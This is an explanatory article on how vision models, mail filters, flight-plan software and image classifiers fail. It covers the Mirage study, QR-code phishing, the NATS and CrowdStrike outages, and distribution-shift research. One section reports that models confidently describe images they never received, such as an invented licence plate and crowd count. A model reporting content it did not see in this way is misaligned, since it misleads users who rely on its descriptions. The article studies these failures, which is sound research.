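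Even the strongest models of 2025 had a lot of trouble reading damaged writing. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut up the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms and joined the pieces into new shapes. They also overlaid the two halves of 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", with the first half in red and the second in green. Ten volunteers, reading in their native languages, identified every idiom and word correctly.

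No model recognised more than about 5% of the idioms. GPT-5 had the best result on the English words, at 20%. No model recognised "hardware", while "keyboard" had a success rate of 56%. The volunteers noticed no real difference in difficulty between the words that were hard for the models and those that were easier.

The instructions may explain some of the gap. The more detailed English prompt described the two halves as "diagonally fused", which is a poor description of red letters printed over green ones. The models were also told to answer without explanation or thinking. A model that can run code might do better by separating the colours first, just as an assistant can call a QR decoder. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the models at the top of Roboflow's ranking.

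### Answers without a picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that models often answer questions about a picture just as confidently when there is no picture. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without images to models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

When asked about a missing picture, the models described it with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Asked about a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked about a missing photograph of a crowd, it reported exactly 98 people. When the researchers told the models to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

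This is the same kind of failure as the restaurant assistant's invented web address, except that here the model has no image at all. If an upload fails and the software doesn't detect it, the user may receive a detailed description of an image the model never received. The problem was less frequent in the companies' own chat products than when the researchers used the models through programming interfaces, but it returned when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". A developer can guard against a failed upload by having ordinary code confirm that an image has arrived before the model runs.

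The same behavior affects test scores. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six widely used visual benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them.

The researchers calculated those percentages without subtracting what a model could score by guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with pictures and guesses at random without them would "keep" 62.5% of its accuracy. The researchers also state that, in every case, the models scored more without images than they gained by having them, but this doesn't match all of their printed counts. Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of the MicroVQA questions without pictures and 69% with them, a gain of about 37 points.

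A further experiment rules out blind luck as the main explanation. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned shortcuts from how people and software had written the questions.

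One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to delete every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68.8% to 23.2%.

The drop in scores makes the models seem to have used the pictures less than they did. If three models guessed at random among five possible answers, at least one would be right on about half of the questions, and the cleaning would delete those questions too. GPT-5.1's 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because many of the remaining questions have wording that points to a wrong answer. The researchers treat the cleaned scores as useful only for comparing the models that took part.

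The study shows that a good score on these benchmarks can't establish how much a model uses the images. It explicitly does not claim that models never use them. The models it covers now have successors, including the Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 models in Roboflow's ranking, and the rates may have changed. A developer can repeat the basic check on any model in an afternoon by asking the same questions with and without the pictures.

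### Missing detail or unused detail

When a model gives a wrong answer about a clear picture, either the encoder failed to pass on the relevant detail, or the detail reached the language model but didn't affect the answer. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues favour the first explanation. They describe models that encode the picture before using the question, so the encoder can't focus on the gap between two circles when the question is about that gap. They also doubt that encoders trained mostly on natural photographs capture exact positions, which people rarely put into words. In several of their tasks, larger pictures made little difference to most models' accuracy, so low resolution doesn't seem to have been the main problem. But they didn't test the explanation by changing an encoder.

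GridProbe includes an experiment of that kind on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which could locate cells in a text grid but usually not in a picture. When the researchers trained only its vision module to read boards, its accuracy on pictures rose from 23.3% to 90.8%, and its success at a maze game that wasn't part of the training rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The language model hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to use positions it received in a suitable form. This is good evidence for a fault on the visual side, though only in one small model. Some of the information may already have been in the vectors before the training, in a form that the language model couldn't use.

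*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) supports the second explanation. Zhang tested three open models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and Zhang converted the contents of the middle layers into words to see which answer ranked first in each. In 68% to 91% of the cases where the final answer was wrong, the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer.

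This is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than it seems. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers nearly always favoured "yes", but when it wrongly answered "yes", they hardly ever favoured "no". The same pattern would appear if the middle layers leaned towards "yes" for every picture.

Zhang also replaced the contents of a middle layer in a failed case with those from a successful one. This almost never corrected the answer, and Zhang concludes that the information in those layers doesn't influence the output. But the two cases always had opposite correct answers. On a yes-or-no question, the model's wrong answer in the failed case was therefore the same as the correct answer in the successful one, so even a replacement that worked perfectly would have left the answer wrong.

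Questions that need outside knowledge give clearer examples of later failures. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models factual questions about pictures, then checked whether the models recognised the subject. To pass, a model had to say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong ones. One model wrongly said that a moth was native to the East Coast of North America, although it correctly confirmed that it was a pale tussock moth. In another case, a model misidentified the subject, mistaking the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing.

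Vo and colleagues found both kinds of failure in all four models. They also trained small classifiers to predict the kind of failure from a model's internal state before it answered. Matching the remedy to the prediction, such as by repairing the image or supplying the subject's name, raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. The experiment was a proof of concept, and a missing fact about a moth is a different problem from a missing module in a QR code.

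The evidence on counting and locating favours a fault in how the encoder records or presents positions. The mirage results also show that a model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the visual information is there, so the wording of a reply doesn't help to tell the two explanations apart.

A developer could use GridProbe's method to distinguish visual problems from decoding problems with QR codes, by giving a model the same code as a photograph and as rows of 0s and 1s. A model that decodes the rows but not the photograph has a visual problem. If it fails on both, better vision won't be enough, because the model can't decode the data even when it's given as text.

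## Conventional software: a link inside a picture, a valid flight plan and a missing field

Conventional decoders read QR codes much more reliably than the neural networks described so far, but software looks for a code only if someone has programmed it to. Some email filters inspected only written links, and criminals exploited this by sending links as QR codes. Gaps in code that used no machine learning have also caused much larger failures. In August 2023, one valid flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the UK. In July 2024, an update to a security product crashed millions of Windows computers.

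### Links that a mail filter can't see

A phishing email typically sends the reader to a fake login page. To stop such emails, a filter extracts the web addresses from each message and checks them, for example against a list of known phishing sites. Addresses written as text are easy to find because the filter can search for strings such as "https://".

If the sender puts the address in a QR code, the message contains a picture instead. The picture file stores pixel colours, usually in compressed form, so the filter's text search finds no link to check. The recipient then scans the screen with a phone, which decodes the picture and offers to open the address. The phone may lack the protections an employer has installed on its computers.

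Security researchers call phishing through QR codes "quishing". Akram, Sood and colleagues (2026) note in *ALFA* that it can get past traditional filters that detect only plain-text links. The failure is silent because the filter returns "no links found" for both a holiday photograph and a code that leads to a fake bank.

The filter can run a QR decoder on every picture and pass any address it finds to the existing checks. This works only if its decoder can read every code that the recipient's phone can. Decoders differ a lot on difficult pictures, as Meta's test with camera glasses showed. Pictures in emails are usually sharper, so the difference should be smaller, but the filter still needs a rule for codes that it detects but can't read. If it treated them as "no link", the addresses would go unchecked, as before. It could instead abstain by holding the message for a person to review.

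### Judging the address or the picture

A filter can also use a trained classifier to catch phishing addresses that aren't yet on any list. In *CIC-Trap4Phish*, Nejati, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers given an image of the QR code with classifiers given the decoded address. They collected about a million addresses, 575,000 of them malicious, and generated a code for each. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, combines the share of flagged codes that were malicious with the share of malicious codes that the classifier flagged.

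| Classifier | Input | F1 score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Picture | 0.883 | 17 hours |
| BERT-Tiny | Address | 0.986 | 28 minutes |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Address | 0.992 | 2.6 hours |
| ModernBERT | Address | 0.993 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | Address | 0.961 | 3.6 hours |

A picture of a QR code contains the whole address, but a picture classifier would have to learn to undo the encoding before it could use a suspicious word in that address. Malicious and harmless codes look alike to the eye. Nejati and colleagues measured how well the two groups of pictures separate, on a scale where 1 means clearly apart and 0 means overlapping, and got 0.002. The picture classifier still did fairly well, possibly because the malicious addresses tended to be longer, and a longer address needs a larger code.

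The scores for the address classifiers may be too high. The harmless addresses came from two collections and the malicious ones from six, with only partial overlap. Malicious addresses were more likely to begin with "https", which is odd because most legitimate websites use it too. If the collections recorded addresses differently, a classifier could have used that difference as a shortcut, and its score would fall on new phishing emails. The shortcut would also exaggerate the advantage over the picture classifier, because the difference would be harder to detect from a picture. The case for decoding doesn't depend on these scores, because a filter can run a decoded address through the checks it already applies to written links.

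Akram and colleagues took the opposite approach with ALFA, which classifies a code by its structure without reading the address. It handles "fancy" codes, which have coloured or rounded modules, logos and background pictures. ALFA converts the image of the code into a grid of 0s and 1s, calculates 24 features of the grid, and passes them to a model from earlier work, trained on 400,000 black-and-white codes. The conversion makes mistakes on decorated codes, so the researchers added a step that restores the finder patterns and other parts whose appearance the QR standard specifies.

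They tested ALFA on 100 decorated codes from 11 online generators, with and without the repair step:

| Codes | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 phishing, without repair | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 phishing, with repair | 44 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 legitimate, without repair | 15 | 34 | 1 |
| 50 legitimate, with repair | 22 | 27 | 1 |

Without repair, 34 of 50 results were wrong, a false positive rate of about 70%. The paper gives this rate as "around 0.7%", so the researchers seem to have added a percent sign to the proportion 0.7. The paper makes the same mistake with the rate of missed phishing codes, which is about 6%, not 0.06%.

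Even with the repair step, ALFA wrongly flagged more than half of the legitimate codes. Suppose a company receives 10,000 decorated codes and 1% of them are phishing. At these rates, ALFA would catch 88 of the 100 phishing codes and flag about 5,350 legitimate ones. With roughly 60 false alarms for each phishing code caught, staff would soon start ignoring the warnings.

The repair step raised the number of correct verdicts on legitimate codes from 15 to 22, even though the parts it restores carry no information about the address. This is a bad sign, because the model was evidently reacting to decoration. It had been trained on plain codes, so decorated codes were out-of-distribution inputs.

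Akram and colleagues also compared a phone app based on ALFA with six existing apps that check the decoded address. On ten phishing and ten legitimate codes, ALFA caught nine of the phishing codes and wrongly flagged four legitimate ones. None of the other six apps wrongly flagged a legitimate code, but five caught half or fewer of the phishing codes. The sixth got all 20 right. The sample is tiny, and the researchers used only codes that their software could detect, so the results aren't enough to rank the apps. They do show that an app can read the address first and still catch phishing. Decoding a QR code only produces text, and the user isn't exposed to the website until a browser opens the address.

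### One flight plan and two places with the code DVL

NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over the UK, lost its automatic flight plan processing at 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday. An internal NATS investigation traced the cause, as did the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed.

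Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, converts the plan to a standard format and adds more waypoints between the original ones. A NATS program called FPRSA-R then works out which part of the route is in UK airspace and sends the details to the controllers' system.

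The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and it complied fully with international rules. FPRSA-R processed it as follows:

1. It searched the expanded route for the point of entry into UK airspace and found APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point and found SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so it wasn't in the airline's original plan, and the program correctly rejected it.
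3. It tried the next candidate, ETRAT, and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It tried DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it.
5. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which comes long before the UK on this route. According to the program's result, the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it.

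The program detected that this was impossible. It raised a critical error, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. Its designers had intended it to do this so that controllers would not receive corrupt data.

Duplicate codes are common, and the CAA panel gives an estimate of more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide that share a code with another. But a shared code was not enough to cause the failure. NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold, including that the two waypoints with the same code lay on opposite sides of UK airspace and that the true exit point was missing from the original plan. The flight had operated before on slightly different tracks without meeting all six. FPRSA-R had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018.

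NATS had foreseen the problem, and its design guide for the program covered duplicate waypoints. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when writing the code, partly because the task was more complex than it had expected. NATS hadn't turned each step of the guide into a formal requirement, and testers judged the program's overall output on many historic and simulated plans.

Both companies told the panel that testing could not reasonably have found so rare a combination. This is convincing for tests on samples of past plans, since 15 million real plans didn't reveal it, but less so for a test written from the design guide. A tester who read the instruction about duplicates could have built one artificial plan to check it, and the panel said it would have expected the companies to test that function.

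### Why the backup stopped too

FPRSA-R had a backup in a separate equipment room, with its own power supply and data feed. When the primary system stopped, the backup took over and received the same flight plan. It ran the same software, so it reached the same impossible route and also stopped, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

The chance of losing both systems is

P(both stop) = P(primary stops) × P(backup stops, given that the primary has stopped)

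If each machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hardware fault on a given day, and the faults are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. But when a flight plan that both machines receive triggers a software fault, the backup is certain to fail if the primary does, so it gives no protection. NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to handle hardware faults and broken connections, which it could do. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving data that had already stopped the primary.

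Restarting FPRSA-R did not fix the problem, because a separate messaging system removed a plan from its queue only after FPRSA-R had finished processing it. After each restart, FPRSA-R received the same plan and stopped again. NATS contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure began. By 12:58 the manufacturer's engineers had told an operator how to isolate the message, before anyone knew what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

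Meanwhile, staff entered about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. The controllers' system held four hours of earlier data, but this became less accurate as flights changed their plans. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and to 30 an hour by 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

NATS estimated that airlines cancelled more than 1,500 flights that day, FlightGlobal reports. The disruption affected over 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure.

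The panel and NATS disagree about whether the whole system should have stopped. NATS argued that the software couldn't tell whether the problem affected one plan or many, and that the error prevented it from completing the checks needed to pass the plan to a person. The manufacturer added that losing a plan could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The panel still concluded that the design should have protected the system better, for example by setting the plan aside. In a report quoted by Computer Weekly, NATS also conceded that a better response would be to "identify and remove the message and avoid a critical exception".

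### Twenty inputs and twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product whose sensor monitors customers' computers for attacks. The company updates the sensor's detection rules far more often than the sensor program itself, by sending out small files that it classifies as configuration data. The sensor also contains machine learning models, which are separate from these rules.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company released a new template for detection rules in February 2024. The template defined 21 fields that a rule could examine, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the same mismatch differently, saying that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21.

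For months, the mismatch had no effect because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so no rule used the missing value. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules. One had a specific criterion for field 21, so the sensor tried to read the twenty-first entry in a list of 20.

Each entry in the list gave the memory location of a value. The list had no twenty-first entry, so the sensor read whatever came next in memory and treated it as a location. In the example crash that CrowdStrike analysed, that location was invalid. When an ordinary application makes this mistake, it usually crashes without affecting other programs. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the mistake stopped the whole computer.

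Several checks had failed to find the fault:

- CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in field 21.
- The stress test used a rule that matched every possible value.
- The program that checks new rules relied on the template's definition, so it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.
- The first four updates to use the template, in March and April, ran normally, according to the company summary that the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe reproduces.

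All of these checks could pass without the sensor reading field 21. The 12 test cases missed the fault, and so would any number of others with the same wildcard. Microsoft's certification tests couldn't cover the July rules either, because they use the rule files that are current when CrowdStrike submits a new version of the sensor.

Microsoft (2024) estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many belonged to organisations that provide critical services, and TechTarget reported disruption at airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies.

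The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so a normal restart could repeat the crash. CrowdStrike's initial fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online.

### Stopping, carrying on or setting the problem aside

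If FPRSA-R had used its result, controllers could have received a false route for an aircraft heading towards them. Stopping was much safer, but it delayed flights whose plans were fine. Setting aside that one plan would have avoided both problems, provided somebody entered it by hand before the aircraft arrived. The system could also have held any later updates to that flight until the original plan was in place, which would have addressed the manufacturer's concern about the order of updates.

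NATS was right that a program can't always determine whether a fault affects only one item. A limit on the number of items the program sets aside would help. For example, FPRSA-R could keep running after one unprocessable plan but stop after three in ten minutes. The threshold would have to be chosen carefully, because a plan can be wrong in a way that the program doesn't detect.

The CrowdStrike sensor did not check the length of the list, so it read past the end and Windows had to stop the computer. If the memory beyond the list had happened to hold a valid location, the sensor would have compared the rule with unrelated data, perhaps missing an attack or reporting a false one. That failure might have been harder to notice than a crash. Since July 2024, CrowdStrike has added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Skipping one faulty rule leaves the computer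 slightly less protected, which is much better than a crash.

A mail filter that ignores QR codes delivers messages containing them by default. Blocking all such messages would also stop tickets and boarding passes, so it is again sensible to hold only those with codes that the filter can't read or that lead to dangerous-looking addresses.

### What other safeguards would have changed

Validation means checking data before a program acts on it, and its value depends on what the check compares the data with. NATS received a valid flight plan, so a stricter format check would not have helped, and rejecting the plan would have been a mistake. FPRSA-R did check its own result and caught the impossible route, but its code had not been tested against the design guide. At CrowdStrike, comparing the template with the sensor's code would have exposed the difference between 21 and 20 before release.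 The company has since added that comparison, and it now tests every new set of rules before sending it out. Mail filters have to decode a picture before they can check the link in it, because a check on written links has nothing to examine until then.

A backup running different software might have kept processing UK flight plans. A second team writing its own program from the NATS design guide might have included the rule about duplicate waypoints. But the first team had found that rule difficult, and two teams can make the same mistake on a hard task. NATS runs different software in parallel for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that the cost of developing and approving it was a major constraint. Keeping the faulty plan away from the existing backup would have been cheaper, and would have been enough in this case.

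A CrowdStrike customer's spare computer would have crashed along with the original if it had the same sensor and update. A spare with a different security product would have kept working, but the customer would have had to maintain both products. A mail service could get a similar benefit from a second QR decoder, which may read codes the first one misses.

Staged release, in which a company sends an update to a small group of machines before the rest, would have helped CrowdStrike most. The new rules crashed a computer the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of notification, so CrowdStrike would have seen the problem quickly in the first group. If that group had contained 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Staging delays the rules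 for the machines that receive them last, which matters when a rule is meant to stop a new attack.

A staged release would have done little to prevent the NATS failure. The fault had been in the software since 2018, and an unusual flight plan, not an update, triggered it. A month-long trial on part of the traffic would have covered at most about 250,000 plans, and the fault didn't appear in the first 15 million.

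## Image classifiers on unfamiliar photographs

The flight plan program in the NATS failure detected that its own result was impossible. An image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, usually has no such check. A classifier trained only to label cats and dogs will label a QR code "cat" or "dog". Researchers have therefore asked how much accuracy classifiers lose on new kinds of picture, and whether software can detect that a picture is unfamiliar before anyone relies on the label.

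Much of this work starts from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. For years, researchers usually measured progress by a classifier's score on its 50,000 standard test pictures.

### New photographs of the same things

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, that was meant to be just like the first. They took 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same platform as before to check them, with much the same instructions. They tested a decade's worth of classifiers, which were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set than on the original. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

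The newest classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. This suggests that the drop did not come from researchers tuning their classifiers against the old test set for years. If that tuning had fitted the classifiers to those particular pictures, the newest ones should have lost the most.

The new pictures were probably a little harder than the originals. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category, then built three test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when they matched its shares as closely as they could. It was 3.2 points lower when they used only pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points higher when they used the most popular pictures in each category. All three sets had correct labels, but the choice of set changed scores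 by about as much as several years of research had.

ObjectNet, also from 2019, contains photographs of household objects deliberately taken at odd angles and in odd settings, such as a chair lying on its side, so classifiers can't rely on the usual view or background. Classifiers lost far more accuracy on it than on ImageNet-V2. ImageNet-C, from the same year, adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage to the original test pictures at five strengths. Classifiers trained on clean pictures also did much worse on these, and the alterations are clearly the cause because nothing else in the pictures changed.

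### A shortcut that failed at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from a hospital network in Indiana.

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on X-rays from the two training hospitals together and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

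Much of the first figure came from using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one has an AUROC of 0.861, because roughly nine in ten of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only about one in five of the others did. Within a single hospital, where this rule is useless, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

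The network could easily have learned to tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could identify which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used different scanners and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

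To test whether the shortcut caused the gap, the researchers built five training sets that differed in how unevenly pneumonia was spread between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

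The balanced set gave the worst result at the training hospitals and the best in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each Indiana figure could be off by about 0.09 either way. In the four unbalanced cases, the gap between the last two columns is too large to be chance. A developer with data from only the first two hospitals would have chosen the network with the strongest shortcut.

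### Accuracy on the line

Despite such cases, a classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures is often a very good guide to its accuracy on new ones. Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet-V2 barely changed the ranking of the classifiers, and that a straight line fitted the scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

They suggest a simple model of how this could happen, while warning that it may not be the true explanation. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties are themselves normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

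Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a higher μ. If the spread of difficulties stays the same, the number inside Φ then falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.34 fits these five results to within about one point:

| Classifier | Old test | New test | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
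| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong correlations in satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue images.

*Effective robustness* is a classifier's accuracy on new data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its score on old data. On the ImageNet line, a classifier that scores 80% on the old test should get 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 73%, its effective robustness is 4.4 points. This measure can't replace accuracy, because a classifier that scores 70% on the old test and 60% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2.5 points, while one that scores 80% and 68.6% has none, despite being more accurate on both tests.

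Special training doesn't always move a classifier off the line. Recht and colleagues tested a classifier trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pictures, and it landed almost exactly on the line on a new version of CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection.

### Where the line breaks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that test sets can hide the problem of shortcuts, even if better classifiers nearly always do better on new data too. A shortcut lowers accuracy only if it fails on the new data. Stanford HAI's article about this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), gives the example of a classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts. If the new photographs come from another country but still show cows on grass, a classifier that relies only on grass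 will do well on both the original test and the new one.

The researchers worked out when a change in the data exposes a shortcut, and showed that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading test sets they examined still showed the line, so those sets are poor tests for shortcuts.

Testing a medical classifier on X-rays from a new hospital may not reveal that it relies on a shortcut. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier that relies on the tube could do well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. To detect this problem, a tester would have to collect X-rays taken before treatment.

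The line can also hide failures within a test set. Suppose classifier B scores higher than classifier A on the old data, and their results on the new data are as follows:

| Part of the new data | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pictures | 70% | 65% |
| The other 40% | 60% | 90% |
| All pictures | 66% | 75% |

B is better overall, as the line would predict, but worse on most of the pictures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for groups of pictures on which the better classifier does worse. In widely used test sets, it found groups in which classifiers with higher accuracy on old data had lower accuracy on new data, and some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. For chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst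 on up to 75% of patients at another, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

A method that searches for reversals will find some by chance, so the size of a group alone doesn't prove that the classifier is using a shortcut. The pictures within a group also shared recognisable content, which randomly selected pictures wouldn't, and this supports the shortcut explanation.

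Poor training data can reverse the usual trend across a whole test set, so that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar photographs have lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to cause this. A classifier can fit wrong labels by using details unrelated to the object, and those details then mislead it on new data.

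### Classifiers trained on the web

CLIP, a model trained to match web pictures to their captions, did much better on the older test sets than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Its effective robustness appears high when measured against the ImageNet line, but that comparison relies on the training data resembling the original test and not the new one. This may not hold for CLIP, because the web is full of blurred photographs, sketches and badly compressed images.

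Researchers still use these tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes experiments that use ImageNet-V2, a set of sketches and a set of artistic renditions as out-of-distribution tests for CLIP.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents pictures meant to be unfamiliar even to a web-trained model. They were made by applying six artificial distortions to ImageNet pictures in 16 broad categories. One distortion rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers cut from other images, and a third turns it into bent vertical lines. One large web-trained model recognised 99.8% of the clean pictures, but only 24.6% of those with stickers and 45.2% of the mosaics.

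The distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. After further training on pictures with the same distortions, the model scored 67.4% on stickers and 80.6% on mosaics. As with the damaged QR codes, training on the exact kind of damage in the test worked well, but the results don't show how the model would handle a seventh distortion.

Nineteen people also took the test, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. The best models roughly matched the best people on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, and clearly beat them on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people were far ahead. The comparison somewhat favors the models, since it takes the best of 58 models for each condition and the best of only 19 people, who had little time.

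The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between models and people was between 0 and 0.4, on a scale where 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that on moderately distorted pictures, people's errors matched other people's more closely than they matched the models'. A person checking a classifier's work therefore can't assume that it labeled the easy-looking pictures correctly.

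### Top probability and energy

If a classifier will inevitably meet pictures it can't handle, a detector that flags them would let it abstain. The simplest detectors use numbers that the classifier already produces. It calculates a score for each label, and a function called softmax converts the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

One detector flags a picture when the highest of these probabilities is below some threshold. Another uses the energy, which is the negative logarithm of the sum in the denominator:

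E = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

High energy suggests an unfamiliar picture. The two detectors can disagree, as these scores for two pictures show:

| Scores | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| 5, −3, −4 | 0.9995 | −5.0 |

Each score in the second row is 5 lower than the one above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities are identical and the first detector can't distinguish the pictures. The energy differs by 5, and a detector with a threshold of −7 would flag only the second picture.

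The second picture might have low scores because it contains little evidence for any label, though what there is favours the first label. Energy would then be the better signal. But standard training optimises only a classifier's probabilities and doesn't require unfamiliar pictures to have low scores, so energy works to the extent that they happen to have them.

### Measuring a detector

Researchers usually rate detectors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar picture has a higher energy than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar pictures have energies of −10, −9 and −6, and two unfamiliar ones have −7 and −5. The unfamiliar picture has the higher energy in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

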